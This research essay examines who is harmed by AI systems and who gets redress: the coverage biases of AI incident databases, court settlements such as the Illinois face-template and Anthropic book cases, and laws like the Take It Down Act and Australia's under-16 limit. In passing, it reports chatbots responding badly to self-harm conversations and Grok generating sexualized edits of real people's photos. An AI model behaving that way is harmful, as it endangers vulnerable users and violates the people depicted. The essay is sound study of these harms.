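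Age appeared three times as often in AIAAIC as in the AI Incident Database. Both databases draw on the same population of people harmed by AI, so the gap must come from how people collected or coded the incidents. Coding certainly added uncertainty. One researcher did most of it, and when a colleague independently classified the first 100 incidents, the two disagreed on 26. They left 130 incidents across the two databases unresolved because the records lacked enough detail.

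Poverty and class appear in few incidents, although most people affected by the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals were not rich. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the AI Incident Database may underrepresent marginalized groups and harms that unfold "as ordinary administration," as they did in Robodebt, the Australian scandal.

### How half the harm becomes a tenth of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognize that AI was involved. A record of it must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If a group's cases are two-thirds as likely as other people's to pass each step, they are about 9 percent as likely to pass all six.

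Suppose AI harms 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the news covers 100 cases from the first group and 10 from the second. If every covered case enters the database, the second group has 10 of the 110 records, or about 9 percent, even though it suffered half the harm. Other levels of coverage give very different results. The last column applies the same arithmetic in reverse to the 34 percent that Richards and colleagues found for vulnerable people.

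| Coverage per case, compared with everyone else | Share of records if the group suffers half the harm | True share of harm if the group has 34% of records |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9% | 84% |
| Half | 33% | 51% |
| Equal | 50% | 34% |
| Double | 67% | 20% |

Nobody has measured the coverage rates, so the 34 percent is compatible with any value in the table's last column. *AI data transparency* (2024) suggests that coverage is likely to favor English-language sources, big technology companies, the Global North and less marginalized groups. This skew is plausible for a credit-scoring system that disadvantages poor neighborhoods in a country with little English-language press. It is less certain for racial bias in the United States, which reporters and researchers have actively looked for. If the skew is absent there, the last row of the table would be closer to the truth.

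The interests of a few people also affect the record. When Mengesha and colleagues did their count, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, that the most active were current or former editors, and that almost all the reports were in English. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and the researchers suspect that the attention to police technology partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

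Rules about what counts as an incident exclude some harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually seldom appear. The AI Incident Database's editors file a statistical finding of discrimination as an "issue" rather than an incident if it contains no identifiable event. The studies of Facebook's effect on student depression would probably not qualify as incidents for the same reason. A count of incidents also gives equal weight to an entry with hundreds of victims and an entry with one.

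### Conclusions that survive the bias

Even in a biased collection, one well-documented case is enough to show that a harm happens. The databases are therefore reliable evidence that AI harms people who never used it, such as the girls in Almendralejo, Spain, whose classmates used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. Once a researcher has removed duplicates, the number of separate cases is also a fair minimum for most harms, though it may be far below the true total. The 447 sexual incidents in the child study span more than a decade, while UNICEF's estimate of the number of children harmed by sexual deepfakes in a single year is more than 2,000 times as high.

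Incident databases cannot show which group suffers most, because they rely on press coverage, which often misses people with little political voice. If most victims in a database were well connected, this could mean that AI harms such people more, or only that reporters hear from them more. Surveys and an organization's own records can avoid this problem.

Comparisons over time are safer if the bias stays constant, because it then cancels out, but press interest in different subjects changes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that coverage of some themes was rising while coverage of others was intermittent or falling.

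Recorded incidents can also rise because more people use a technology, even when it fails less often. Mengesha and colleagues found two chatbot self-harm incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures and web traffic data, they estimated that American users' conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60 to about 33 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, because they come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's.

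## Court records: who was compensated, and how soon

Incident databases contain little about what victims received afterwards. Court and government records are more useful because they date each verdict, settlement or refund and usually give the sum. They allow a rough test of the prediction that people with little political voice get less redress, and get it later.

### Eleven claimants and groups

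In this table, the date of first documented harm is the earliest date of harm in the records, which may be years before anyone complained. The years are counted from that date to the first payment, settlement or favorable ruling.

| Harmed person or group | First documented harm | First payment, settlement or ruling | Years | Amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles | Her childhood | Verdict, March 2026; both companies have appealed | Several | $6 million | $6 million |
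| Children in New Mexico | By December 2023, when the state sued Meta | Verdict, March 2026; Meta says it will appeal | At least 2 | $942 million | Nothing directly |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 | Settlement, June 2024 | 4 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | 2024 | Ruling that his suit can proceed, November 2026 | 2 | None yet | None yet |
| Facebook users in Illinois | 2011 | Settlement, 2020; checks sent in 2022 | 9 | $650 million | About $397 per claimant |
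| Australians with Robodebts | 2015 | Ruling, 2019; refunds from 2020 | 4 | Refunds plus A$587 million | At most about A$1,500 besides the refund |
| Dutch parents | 2012 | Promise of payment, December 2020 | 8 | Depends on number of families | At least €30,000 per family |
| Rohingya | 2017 | Suit filed in 2021; no known award | None yet | None known | None known |
| Facebook moderators, United States | 2017 | Settlement, May 2020 | 3 | $52 million | About $4,600 on average |
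| Facebook moderators, Kenya | 2019 | Ruling that Meta can face suit, February 2023 | 4 | None known | None known |
| Book authors | 2021 | Settlement, September 2025; final approval, July 2026 | 4 | $1.5 billion | About $3,100 per book |

Groups with more political voice did not consistently wait less. Authors have a strong voice and American content moderators have little, but both groups had a settlement within about four years. Most of the Dutch parents could vote, yet they waited eight years. The amounts of compensation varied far more than the waiting times.

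### The March 2026 verdicts

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. To get around Section 230, her lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

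New Mexico's verdict came a day earlier. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each came to $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million* (Maruf, 2026) reports that the judge declined to order changes to the company's algorithms because that "would likely violate the First Amendment and Section 230." The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the two sums equal about six days of profit.

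Individual children receive no money directly from the New Mexico case or from a much larger deal that ended a trial in Oakland, California, in August. Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general about $18 billion over ten years, but about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments (Meta, 2026). The states can spend the money on online safety for young people or on other priorities. New Mexico stayed out because it had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

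Much less is public about what individual teenagers receive. Courts have grouped more than 3,000 cases in a California proceeding and over 3,000 more in a federal one. Judges choose a few as "bellwethers," test cases whose verdicts help lawyers estimate what the rest are worth. Many of these test cases now settle before a jury decides them. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, describes two teenagers, from Mississippi and Illinois, who settled with all four companies by early November on confidential terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told her that these settlements leave the other claimants without the information the bellwethers were meant to provide.

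The companies have a strong reason to settle, because if 6,000 cases each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $36 billion. But another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have decent defenses, because it is hard to prove that one feature harmed one particular girl. The natural experiments on social media don't solve that problem, since they estimate average effects on whole groups.

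### Refunds from governments

A test case against Robodebt also ended too early. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in Australia's Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The government reduced her debt to zero, which left the judge with little to decide. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

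Refunds began in 2020, and a class action added A$112 million in compensation. After the royal commission published its evidence, the lawyers went back to court, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The inquiry therefore seems to have raised total compensation to about five times the earlier amount.

In the Netherlands, the cabinet promised €30,000 to each affected family less than a week after the parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. Families did not have to prove losses of that size. A flat sum reaches people quickly, but it could fall well short of the losses of a family that had lost its home.

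### Moderators in two countries

Content moderators review posts flagged by users or software, including videos of killings and child abuse, and decide whether to remove them. Many worked for Facebook through contractors in the United States and Kenya, so the moderators in these two countries are the most closely matched pair of groups in the table.

Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, sued Facebook in September 2018, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Twenty months later the company agreed to pay $52 million to settle the claims of about 11,250 people who had moderated its content in four states. Each could receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000.

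Daniel Motaung worked as a content moderator in Nairobi in 2019 for a contractor called Sama. He lost his job after trying to organize a union, and he sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did not trade in Kenya. A judge rejected this argument in February 2023, and so did the Court of Appeal in September 2024. More than 180 other moderators sued over mass layoffs, and by December 2024 a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

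After 28 months, longer than the American case had taken to settle, the Kenyan judges were still deciding whether their courts had jurisdiction over Meta. Both groups were contract workers without lobbyists, but the Americans sued in Facebook's home state, where the company could hardly dispute the court's jurisdiction. A class settlement also let Facebook settle thousands of possible claims in one agreement.

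The comparison is imperfect because the Kenyan cases also concern dismissals and union organizing, which are harder to settle with a single payment for trauma. The moderators in Kenya also earned far less than the Americans, which would lower any damages based on lost wages and give the company less reason to settle early.

### One face-scanning feature, three legal outcomes

Around 2011, Facebook began suggesting the names of people in users' photographs, using software that made a numerical template of each face. The feature worked the same way across the United States, but redress depended on where a person lived.

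| Where the user lived | Law on face templates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A 2008 statute lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation | $650 million, paid to users and their lawyers |
| Texas | A 2009 statute lets only the attorney general sue | $1.4 billion, paid to the state under a 2024 settlement |
| Most other states | No comparable statute | No comparable payment |

People in Illinois and neighboring Indiana generally have about the same political voice, but only those in Illinois had a law that let them sue, and the legislature had passed it before the feature existed. The company and the software were the same in both states, so this is good evidence that legal form matters in its own right.

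Facebook argued that the Illinois users lacked standing to sue, which requires a real injury, because they had not lost money or anything else. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that making a face template without consent was a sufficient injury.

The US Supreme Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked people as possible terrorists because their names resembled names on a government list. A class of 8,185 people sued. The court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses. The other 6,332, whose files contained the same false alert, had no claim in federal court. By this reasoning, someone whose face wrongly comes up in a police search but who never hears from the police might also have no claim.

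The lawyers in the Illinois case worked on a contingency fee, a share of whatever they win. This largely solves the problem Mancur Olson described, that large groups do not organize, because no victim has to attend a meeting or give money. If a million people lose $20 each and a lawsuit costs $500,000, a lawyer who would get a quarter of the $20 million can expect $1 million on average even with a one-in-five chance of winning, so the case is worth bringing.

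Lawyers can work on contingency only if the likely payment is large, and that often depends on a statute that fixes the damages. With about 6.9 million people in the Illinois class, even $1,000 each would have come to $6.9 billion. Facebook paid about 9 percent of that. Without the fixed sum, each person would have had to prove a loss from the face template, and most probably had none they could measure.

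Fixed sums can also produce absurd totals. In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in September 2026 that Meta had made 26 misleading statements to users about their data. It multiplied these by the number of people in the state who might have seen them and got more than 43 million violations. At $5,000 each, the law would have allowed over $219 billion, and the judge awarded $25 billion (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). That is nearly $18,000 for every active Facebook user in New Mexico, although the money would go to the state. Legal experts interviewed for the article said Meta has a good chance of getting the award reduced on appeal, partly because the state did not prove that particular people had seen the statements.

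### Authors, who have a strong voice

Book authors are a useful check on the thesis because they have professional organizations, publishers with lobbyists, and easy access to the press. Starting in 2021, the AI company Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Three writers sued in August 2024. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled within three months.

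The $1.5 billion covers about 482,000 books. Copyright law sets damages of at least $750 for each work and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful, so the company faced a total of about $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement paid about $3,000 per book, usually to be shared between author and publisher. If a copy of each book would have cost $20, that is about 150 times the price. The law sets no comparable amounts for a person wrongly jailed for a night.

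Despite their profession's strong voice, some authors got nothing from the settlement. It covered only books whose copyright owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office, roughly one for every 14 or 15 copies downloaded. Many of the other copies were duplicates, but some were of books by authors who had never registered, including authors abroad who had no particular reason to.

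### Wrongful arrests

Class actions are rarely practical for wrongful arrests, because no statute sets the damages and the facts of each arrest differ. Robert Williams spent a night in custody (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*), and more than four years later Detroit paid him $300,000. His lawyers were from the ACLU, which does not need a share of the award to take a case.

People arrested after a false match need more than money. Officers in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested a 38-year-old father after a false match, which cost him $45,000 (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*). A court also separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained. Robert Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child, is suing a city, two individuals and a sheriff, and also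 wants the court to restrain the police in future, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

The Kentucky ruling of November 2026 could make suits like these easier to win. According to ID Tech, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's claims of false arrest and malicious prosecution against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer relied on the match alone.

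Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but a decision by the federal appeals court above him would bind federal trial courts in Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee as well. It would also weaken the defense of qualified immunity, which usually succeeds unless earlier rulings made the right clear.

The ruling may help fewer people than it seems to, because it covers only "uncorroborated" conclusions by AI. In at least seven known cases, a witness also picked the suspect from a lineup. That identification was probably not independent evidence, but a police lawyer could call it corroboration.

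### Does voice or legal form explain more?

Influence over the rules and a practical way to sue usually go together, so the informative cases are those where people had only one of them. American moderators and Illinois Facebook users had little influence over the rules, but they had a suitable court and lawyers willing to wait for payment, and they were paid. The women in the Minnesota case had enough influence to help pass a statute, but the statute gave them no claim, and they received nothing.

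The Rohingya's injuries were far graver than the collection of face templates in the Illinois case, but their claim was harder to win. Edelson, one of the firms that won the Illinois settlement from Meta, sued the company on their behalf in California in December 2021 and asked for more than $150 billion. The lawyers asked the court to apply Myanmar law if Meta used Section 230 as a defense. California normally allows two years for injury claims, and the suit came more than four years after the killings. Most of the victims had spent those years in refugee camps in Bangladesh, with little means of finding an American lawyer. The plaintiffs also had to show that Facebook's conduct caused particular deaths, which no inquiry has managed to do.

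On this evidence, legal form explains better than influence who gets paid after a harm. Influence matters earlier, when legislators decide which injuries carry set damages. In Illinois, the state branch of the ACLU pressed for the 2008 law after a company that held customers' fingerprints went bankrupt. Publishers and authors have lobbied over copyright for generations. No comparable lobby ever wrote a schedule of damages for people whom the police or a welfare office wrongly accuse. Influence could plausibly affect compensation through law in this way, but eleven cases, chosen partly because they are well known, cannot establish how often it does.

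### Claims that nobody filed

Only about 1.6 million of the 6.9 million eligible Illinois users filed a claim. The $397 checks were large partly because so few people filed. If all 6.9 million had, each would have received less than $100.

Others cannot sue because, under the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Heck v. Humphrey*, a convicted person generally cannot claim damages for a wrongful conviction until a court or an official has overturned it. Someone who pleaded guilty after a false match to avoid a longer sentence would therefore have to get the conviction overturned before suing. Very few defendants in Miami learned that police had used face recognition, so most would not know there was a match to challenge.

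These missing claims could hide the difference that the prediction concerns. Suppose police wrongly arrest 100 people in each of two groups. Fifty people in the first group and five in the second sue, and each wins $300,000. The two groups would appear to be treated equally in court records, but average compensation across everyone wrongly arrested would be $150,000 in the first group and $15,000 in the second.

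To detect this, researchers would need a list of the people harmed that does not depend on who sued. Robodebt is one of the few cases with such a list, because the government knew the name of everyone it had charged, so it could refund people who had never complained.

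## The laws that followed: whom they cover and what changed

Compensation goes to people a technology has already harmed, while rules are supposed to prevent future harm. The best way to judge a rule is therefore to compare conditions before and after it took effect. The date to use depends on the place and the rule.

| Technology and place | Wide use | First documented harm | First binding rule |
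|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, Detroit police | 2017 | July 2019, arrest of Michael Oliver | 2019 police board policy; 2024 rules that a court can enforce |
| Social media, children in Australia | 2006, when Facebook opened to the public | 2004–06, at American colleges | Age limit, December 2025 |
| Synthetic sexual images, United States | Late 2017 | Late 2017 | July 2019 in Virginia; May 2025 nationwide |
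| Grok's edits of photographs, worldwide | December 2025 | December 2025 | Laws already in force in many countries |

Australia's age limit came about nineteen years after Facebook opened to the public, but only three years after Braghieri and his colleagues published their estimate of Facebook's effect on students. Virginia gave victims of sexual deepfakes a law to rely on within two years, while victims in states that passed no such law had to wait for Congress.

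### Detroit's face searches

Detroit police used face recognition for nearly two years without a written policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. In 2019, the city's police board approved a policy that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and forbade officers to arrest anyone based on a match alone. Officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023.

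Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams went much further. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), police may no longer put someone in a lineup solely because the software picked them out. A match plus a lineup is never enough for a warrant. Detectives must also document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. If anyone is charged, prosecutors must receive the record of the face recognition search. The police also had to audit every warrant since 2017 that relied on face recognition, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

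Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The number fell 91 percent from 2023 to 2025. The department credits the settlement rules, which it adopted in August 2024, but they cannot fully explain the fall, which must have begun earlier. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 58 searches in the first seven months of 2024, twice as many as they ran in the entire year. The police chief had announced tighter policies in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

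LaDonna Crutchfield alleges in a 2025 lawsuit that face recognition led to her wrongful arrest in January 2024, but Detroit police deny using it. No wrongful arrest from a search under the August 2024 rules is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the rules work, because police now run far fewer searches. The 351 searches they ran in 2020, 2021 and 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.1 wrongful arrests even if officers had investigated no more carefully than before. The drop in searches probably protected more people than the new lineup rules did.

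Detroit police still use face recognition almost entirely to search for Black people. All but four of the people they searched for in 2020 were Black, as were all nine in 2025, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026). This is partly because more than three-quarters of Detroit's residents are Black. Far fewer Black residents now risk a false match, but nearly all of the remaining risk still falls on Black residents.

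The objection that fewer searches leave violent crimes unsolved could be right, but the city has no data to test it. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60 percent of searches in 2020, and the department has no figures on how many searches ever led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement binds only Detroit, not the other Michigan departments that have the State Police run searches for them.

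### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish a real or synthetic intimate image of someone without their consent. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it, so it would not have helped Molly Kelley in Minnesota. It also gives victims no right to sue.

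James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated sexual images and sent some of the images to their mothers and co-workers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says he also made obscene videos using the faces of boys from his community. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that sentence presumably reflects his other crimes, because the Act allows at most two years for an offense against an adult and three years if the victim is a child.

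Strahler's victims were private people, but several later actions concerned famous ones. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two web domains that held hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, lists legislators, royalty and first ladies among the women depicted. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes two more prosecutions, which began in May 2026. One man allegedly posted fakes of politicians, actresses and musicians. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly targeted at least 50 women, some famous and some not, and altered graduation photographs from a high school yearbook.

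More than half of the people in the 4chan images that Cui and her colleagues collected were not celebrities. The federal cases so far have mostly involved celebrities, though four cases are too few to establish a pattern. Prosecutors may have started with the largest sites and the most prolific posters, whose targets tend to be famous. Private victims are also harder for investigators to identify.

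The removal rule could help private people more, since anyone can file a request. An experiment from before the rule took effect suggests why legal force matters. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that University of Michigan researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people to X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. Copyright owners had legal backing that people in nude images lacked, and the same advantage helped authors win compensation.

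The FTC now enforces the 48-hour rule. It reminded 15 large platforms of their duty before the deadline (FTC, 2026). It then warned 12 nudify websites that each violation could cost them up to $53,088 (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). Victims still have to find the images themselves and start again whenever one reappears on a new site. Qiwei Li, who led the Michigan experiment, also worries that fast mandatory removals will take down legitimate material.

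### Did fake sexual images become rarer?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared activity on three websites before and after the House of Representatives passed the Act in April 2025. MrDeepFakes shut down a week after the vote, so the study measures the combined effect of both events. For each section of a site that hosted fakes, they built a comparison from the same site's other sexual sections, weighted to match the section's earlier activity. They estimated the effect as the later difference between the section and its comparison.

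The fakes did not decline. On one site, the section for fakes received about 737 more posts a week than its comparison and 111 more new contributors. On 4chan's board for sexual requests, the gap was about 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read the titles and text of 1,000 requests on that board, and 86 percent asked for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

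These results are good evidence that the vote and the shutdown did not suppress the practice, but poor evidence that they made it worse. AI image tools improved quickly in 2025, which would have raised activity in the sections for fakes but not in the sections used for comparison. On the site with 737 extra posts, the rise began in March, before the vote. The data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to remove anything and before anyone had been convicted. Repeating the study with data from late 2026 would be a much better test of the Act.

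### Election deepfakes and intimate ones

State laws covered intimate deepfakes before election deepfakes, even though legislators are themselves possible targets of the latter. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in July 2019, and Texas banned deceptive election deepfakes that September. In October, California's governor signed bills on both subjects on the same day.

Laws on intimate deepfakes then spread to more states than laws on election deepfakes. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted about 28 states with an election deepfake law by 2025. Beck reports that almost every state had some kind of deepfake law before Congress acted, so nearly 20 states must have regulated other deepfakes, mostly sexual ones, but not election ones. Free-speech objections are part of the reason. Political speech receives the strongest constitutional protection, and a federal judge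 struck down California's newer election deepfake rules in 2025.

The simple view that politicians protect themselves first fits Congress better than it fits the states. Congress's 2019 law on deepfakes concerned foreign interference, and it did not make publishing a fake nude a crime until more than five years later. Even so, the evidence from the states counts against that view.

### Existing laws and Grok

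The governments that responded to Grok's sexualized images in January 2026 mostly used powers they already had. Britain's regulator asked X and xAI how they were complying with the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images of children once they know about them. India gave X 72 hours to take down unlawful images, but the deadline passed without any public update, according to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). In Poland, the speaker of parliament could only use the scandal to argue for a digital safety law the country did not yet have.

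X restricted the feature within about two weeks, and far fewer of Grok's images then showed people in minimal clothing. The threat of existing laws probably led to this change, along with bad publicity and the loss of access to Indonesia and Malaysia. No new statute was responsible for it.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools shows the risk of writing a new law quickly. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both the tools and Elon Musk but thinks the statute is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If the courts agree, the people it was meant to protect will have lost time as well as the law's protection.

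### Australia's age limit

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The platforms soon restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator (eSafety, 2026). Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account.

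The University of Newcastle followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 from before Australia's age limit until three months after it took effect. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. Between 15 and 19 percent of the teenagers reported using a fake account.

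The regulator's own evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), found a similar result in a sample of 803 children aged 10 to 15. Fewer had accounts than before, but more than 80 percent still used at least one restricted platform. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that about half of those still using the apps said nobody had checked their age. The regulator blames the companies. Regulatory lag lasts until a law is enforced, so Australia's may not be over.

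Low compliance also spoils the natural experiment that researchers had hoped for. If leaving social media improves a teenager's mood by 0.1 standard deviations, and 15 percent of under-16s leave because of the law, average mood among under-16s would rise by only 0.015 standard deviations. That is too little for even the regulator's two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families to detect reliably. Most friends also remain online, so researchers cannot yet use the law to test Felton's argument that whole groups have to leave together.

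The benefits may come later, from children who never open an account. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research that supports this idea but also suggests that parents and schools may matter just as much as restrictions.

The limit may also harm some of the people it is meant to protect. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that many critics accept that social media can be harmful but stress how much young people rely on it for contact and information. A gay teenager in a small town, or one kept at home by illness, may have few other places to meet people. Obeying the rule while classmates evade it would especially isolate such a teenager, and the loss would barely show in an average across all teenagers. The early surveys cannot settle whether the limit causes this harm, because so few children have left social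 media.

Australian children had no vote on the social media age limit, and *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) describes their experiences of it as important but little studied. Two 15-year-olds challenged the law in Australia's High Court before it took effect. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have moved toward similar limits without waiting for evidence on mental health.

### Whom European and Colorado law leaves out

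The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the broadest AI law so far. It bans police from running live face recognition in public places, but lets governments allow it for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. It does not ban searches of recorded pictures, the kind Detroit police run. It bans workplaces and schools from using software meant to read emotions, but does not ban its use at borders.

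Migrants and criminal suspects therefore get weaker protection than employees and pupils. Police and migration authorities also register their riskier systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see, which makes it hard for an asylum seeker's lawyer to learn that software was used in the case. Existing large EU migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

Some of this secrecy has a reason, since publishing the details of a police system could help criminals evade it. The Act's drafters also considered migrants. They put most AI used in asylum and border decisions in the "high-risk" category, which carries stricter duties than those for ordinary commercial software. But secrecy removes a check on these systems that matters most to people who cannot vote.

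The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, welfare benefits or asylum. On May 7, 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them, and most now start in December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply because the technical standards were not ready. The same agreement reportedly adds a ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images, which had become a scandal only months before. James Q. Wilson's theory would predict both changes, since Grok's victims made a far more vivid story than people whom a benefits program might wrongly reject next year.

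Colorado's law had a similar fate. In 2024 the state passed a broad statute requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important services. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Rose (2026), writing two weeks before the new start date, mentions in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the state has since repealed and replaced the statute, so the original never took effect. Developers and business groups had lobbied against it from the start. It covered future job applicants and tenants, who were too scattered to organize, as Olson would have expected.

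### A law that hurt the people it covered

In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a pair of bills meant to protect victims of sex trafficking. The law removed part of the legal immunity of websites that knowingly help traffickers or promote prostitution, and it let survivors sue such sites. Two large sex-advertising sites stopped operating within two weeks of the vote.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarize a 2022 study of what followed, in which Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or on violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visitors increased on foreign sites that US law could not reach.

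Many sex workers reported that the law made their lives more dangerous. They had used the now-closed websites to screen clients and avoid working on the street. In *Erased*, a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about a third of online sex workers said violence from clients had increased, and more than 70 percent said their income had become less secure. Only about 100 online workers answered, and the group recruited them through its own networks, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers in general. By early 2021, federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

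This is the strongest evidence against the idea that faster legislation would solve the problem. Sex workers have about as little political influence as anyone in the United States, because asking for help can mean admitting to a crime. The harm to them here came from a rule rather than from delay, and legislators passed that rule by overwhelming majorities on behalf of a sympathetic group that partly overlapped with sex workers. Survivors who wanted the right to sue could reasonably weigh the law differently.

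### Data centers and their neighbors

Disputes over data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI depends on, are one test of what a local vote can do. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, considered annexing the site of a proposed data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the center access to city water. Residents packed public meetings to object to the water and electricity it would use, and the council, which they elect, unanimously rejected the plan.

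Residents of southwest Memphis, Tennessee, had no such vote to influence before xAI opened a data center there in 2024 to train Grok. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company ran gas turbines for months before it had an air permit. County officials accepted that temporary turbines did not need a permit in their first year. The county held a public hearing in April 2025 and approved 15 permanent turbines that July, over the objections of many residents.

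The contrast fits the claim that people with less say over a decision bear more of the burden, but the two cases differ in other ways. Memphis residents could also vote for their mayor and council, and they had national press attention and experienced environmental lawyers. Tucson's council happened to control something the developer wanted, and it decided a year later, when more Americans had heard of fights over data centers. Two well-known disputes are also weak evidence of what happens in the average town.

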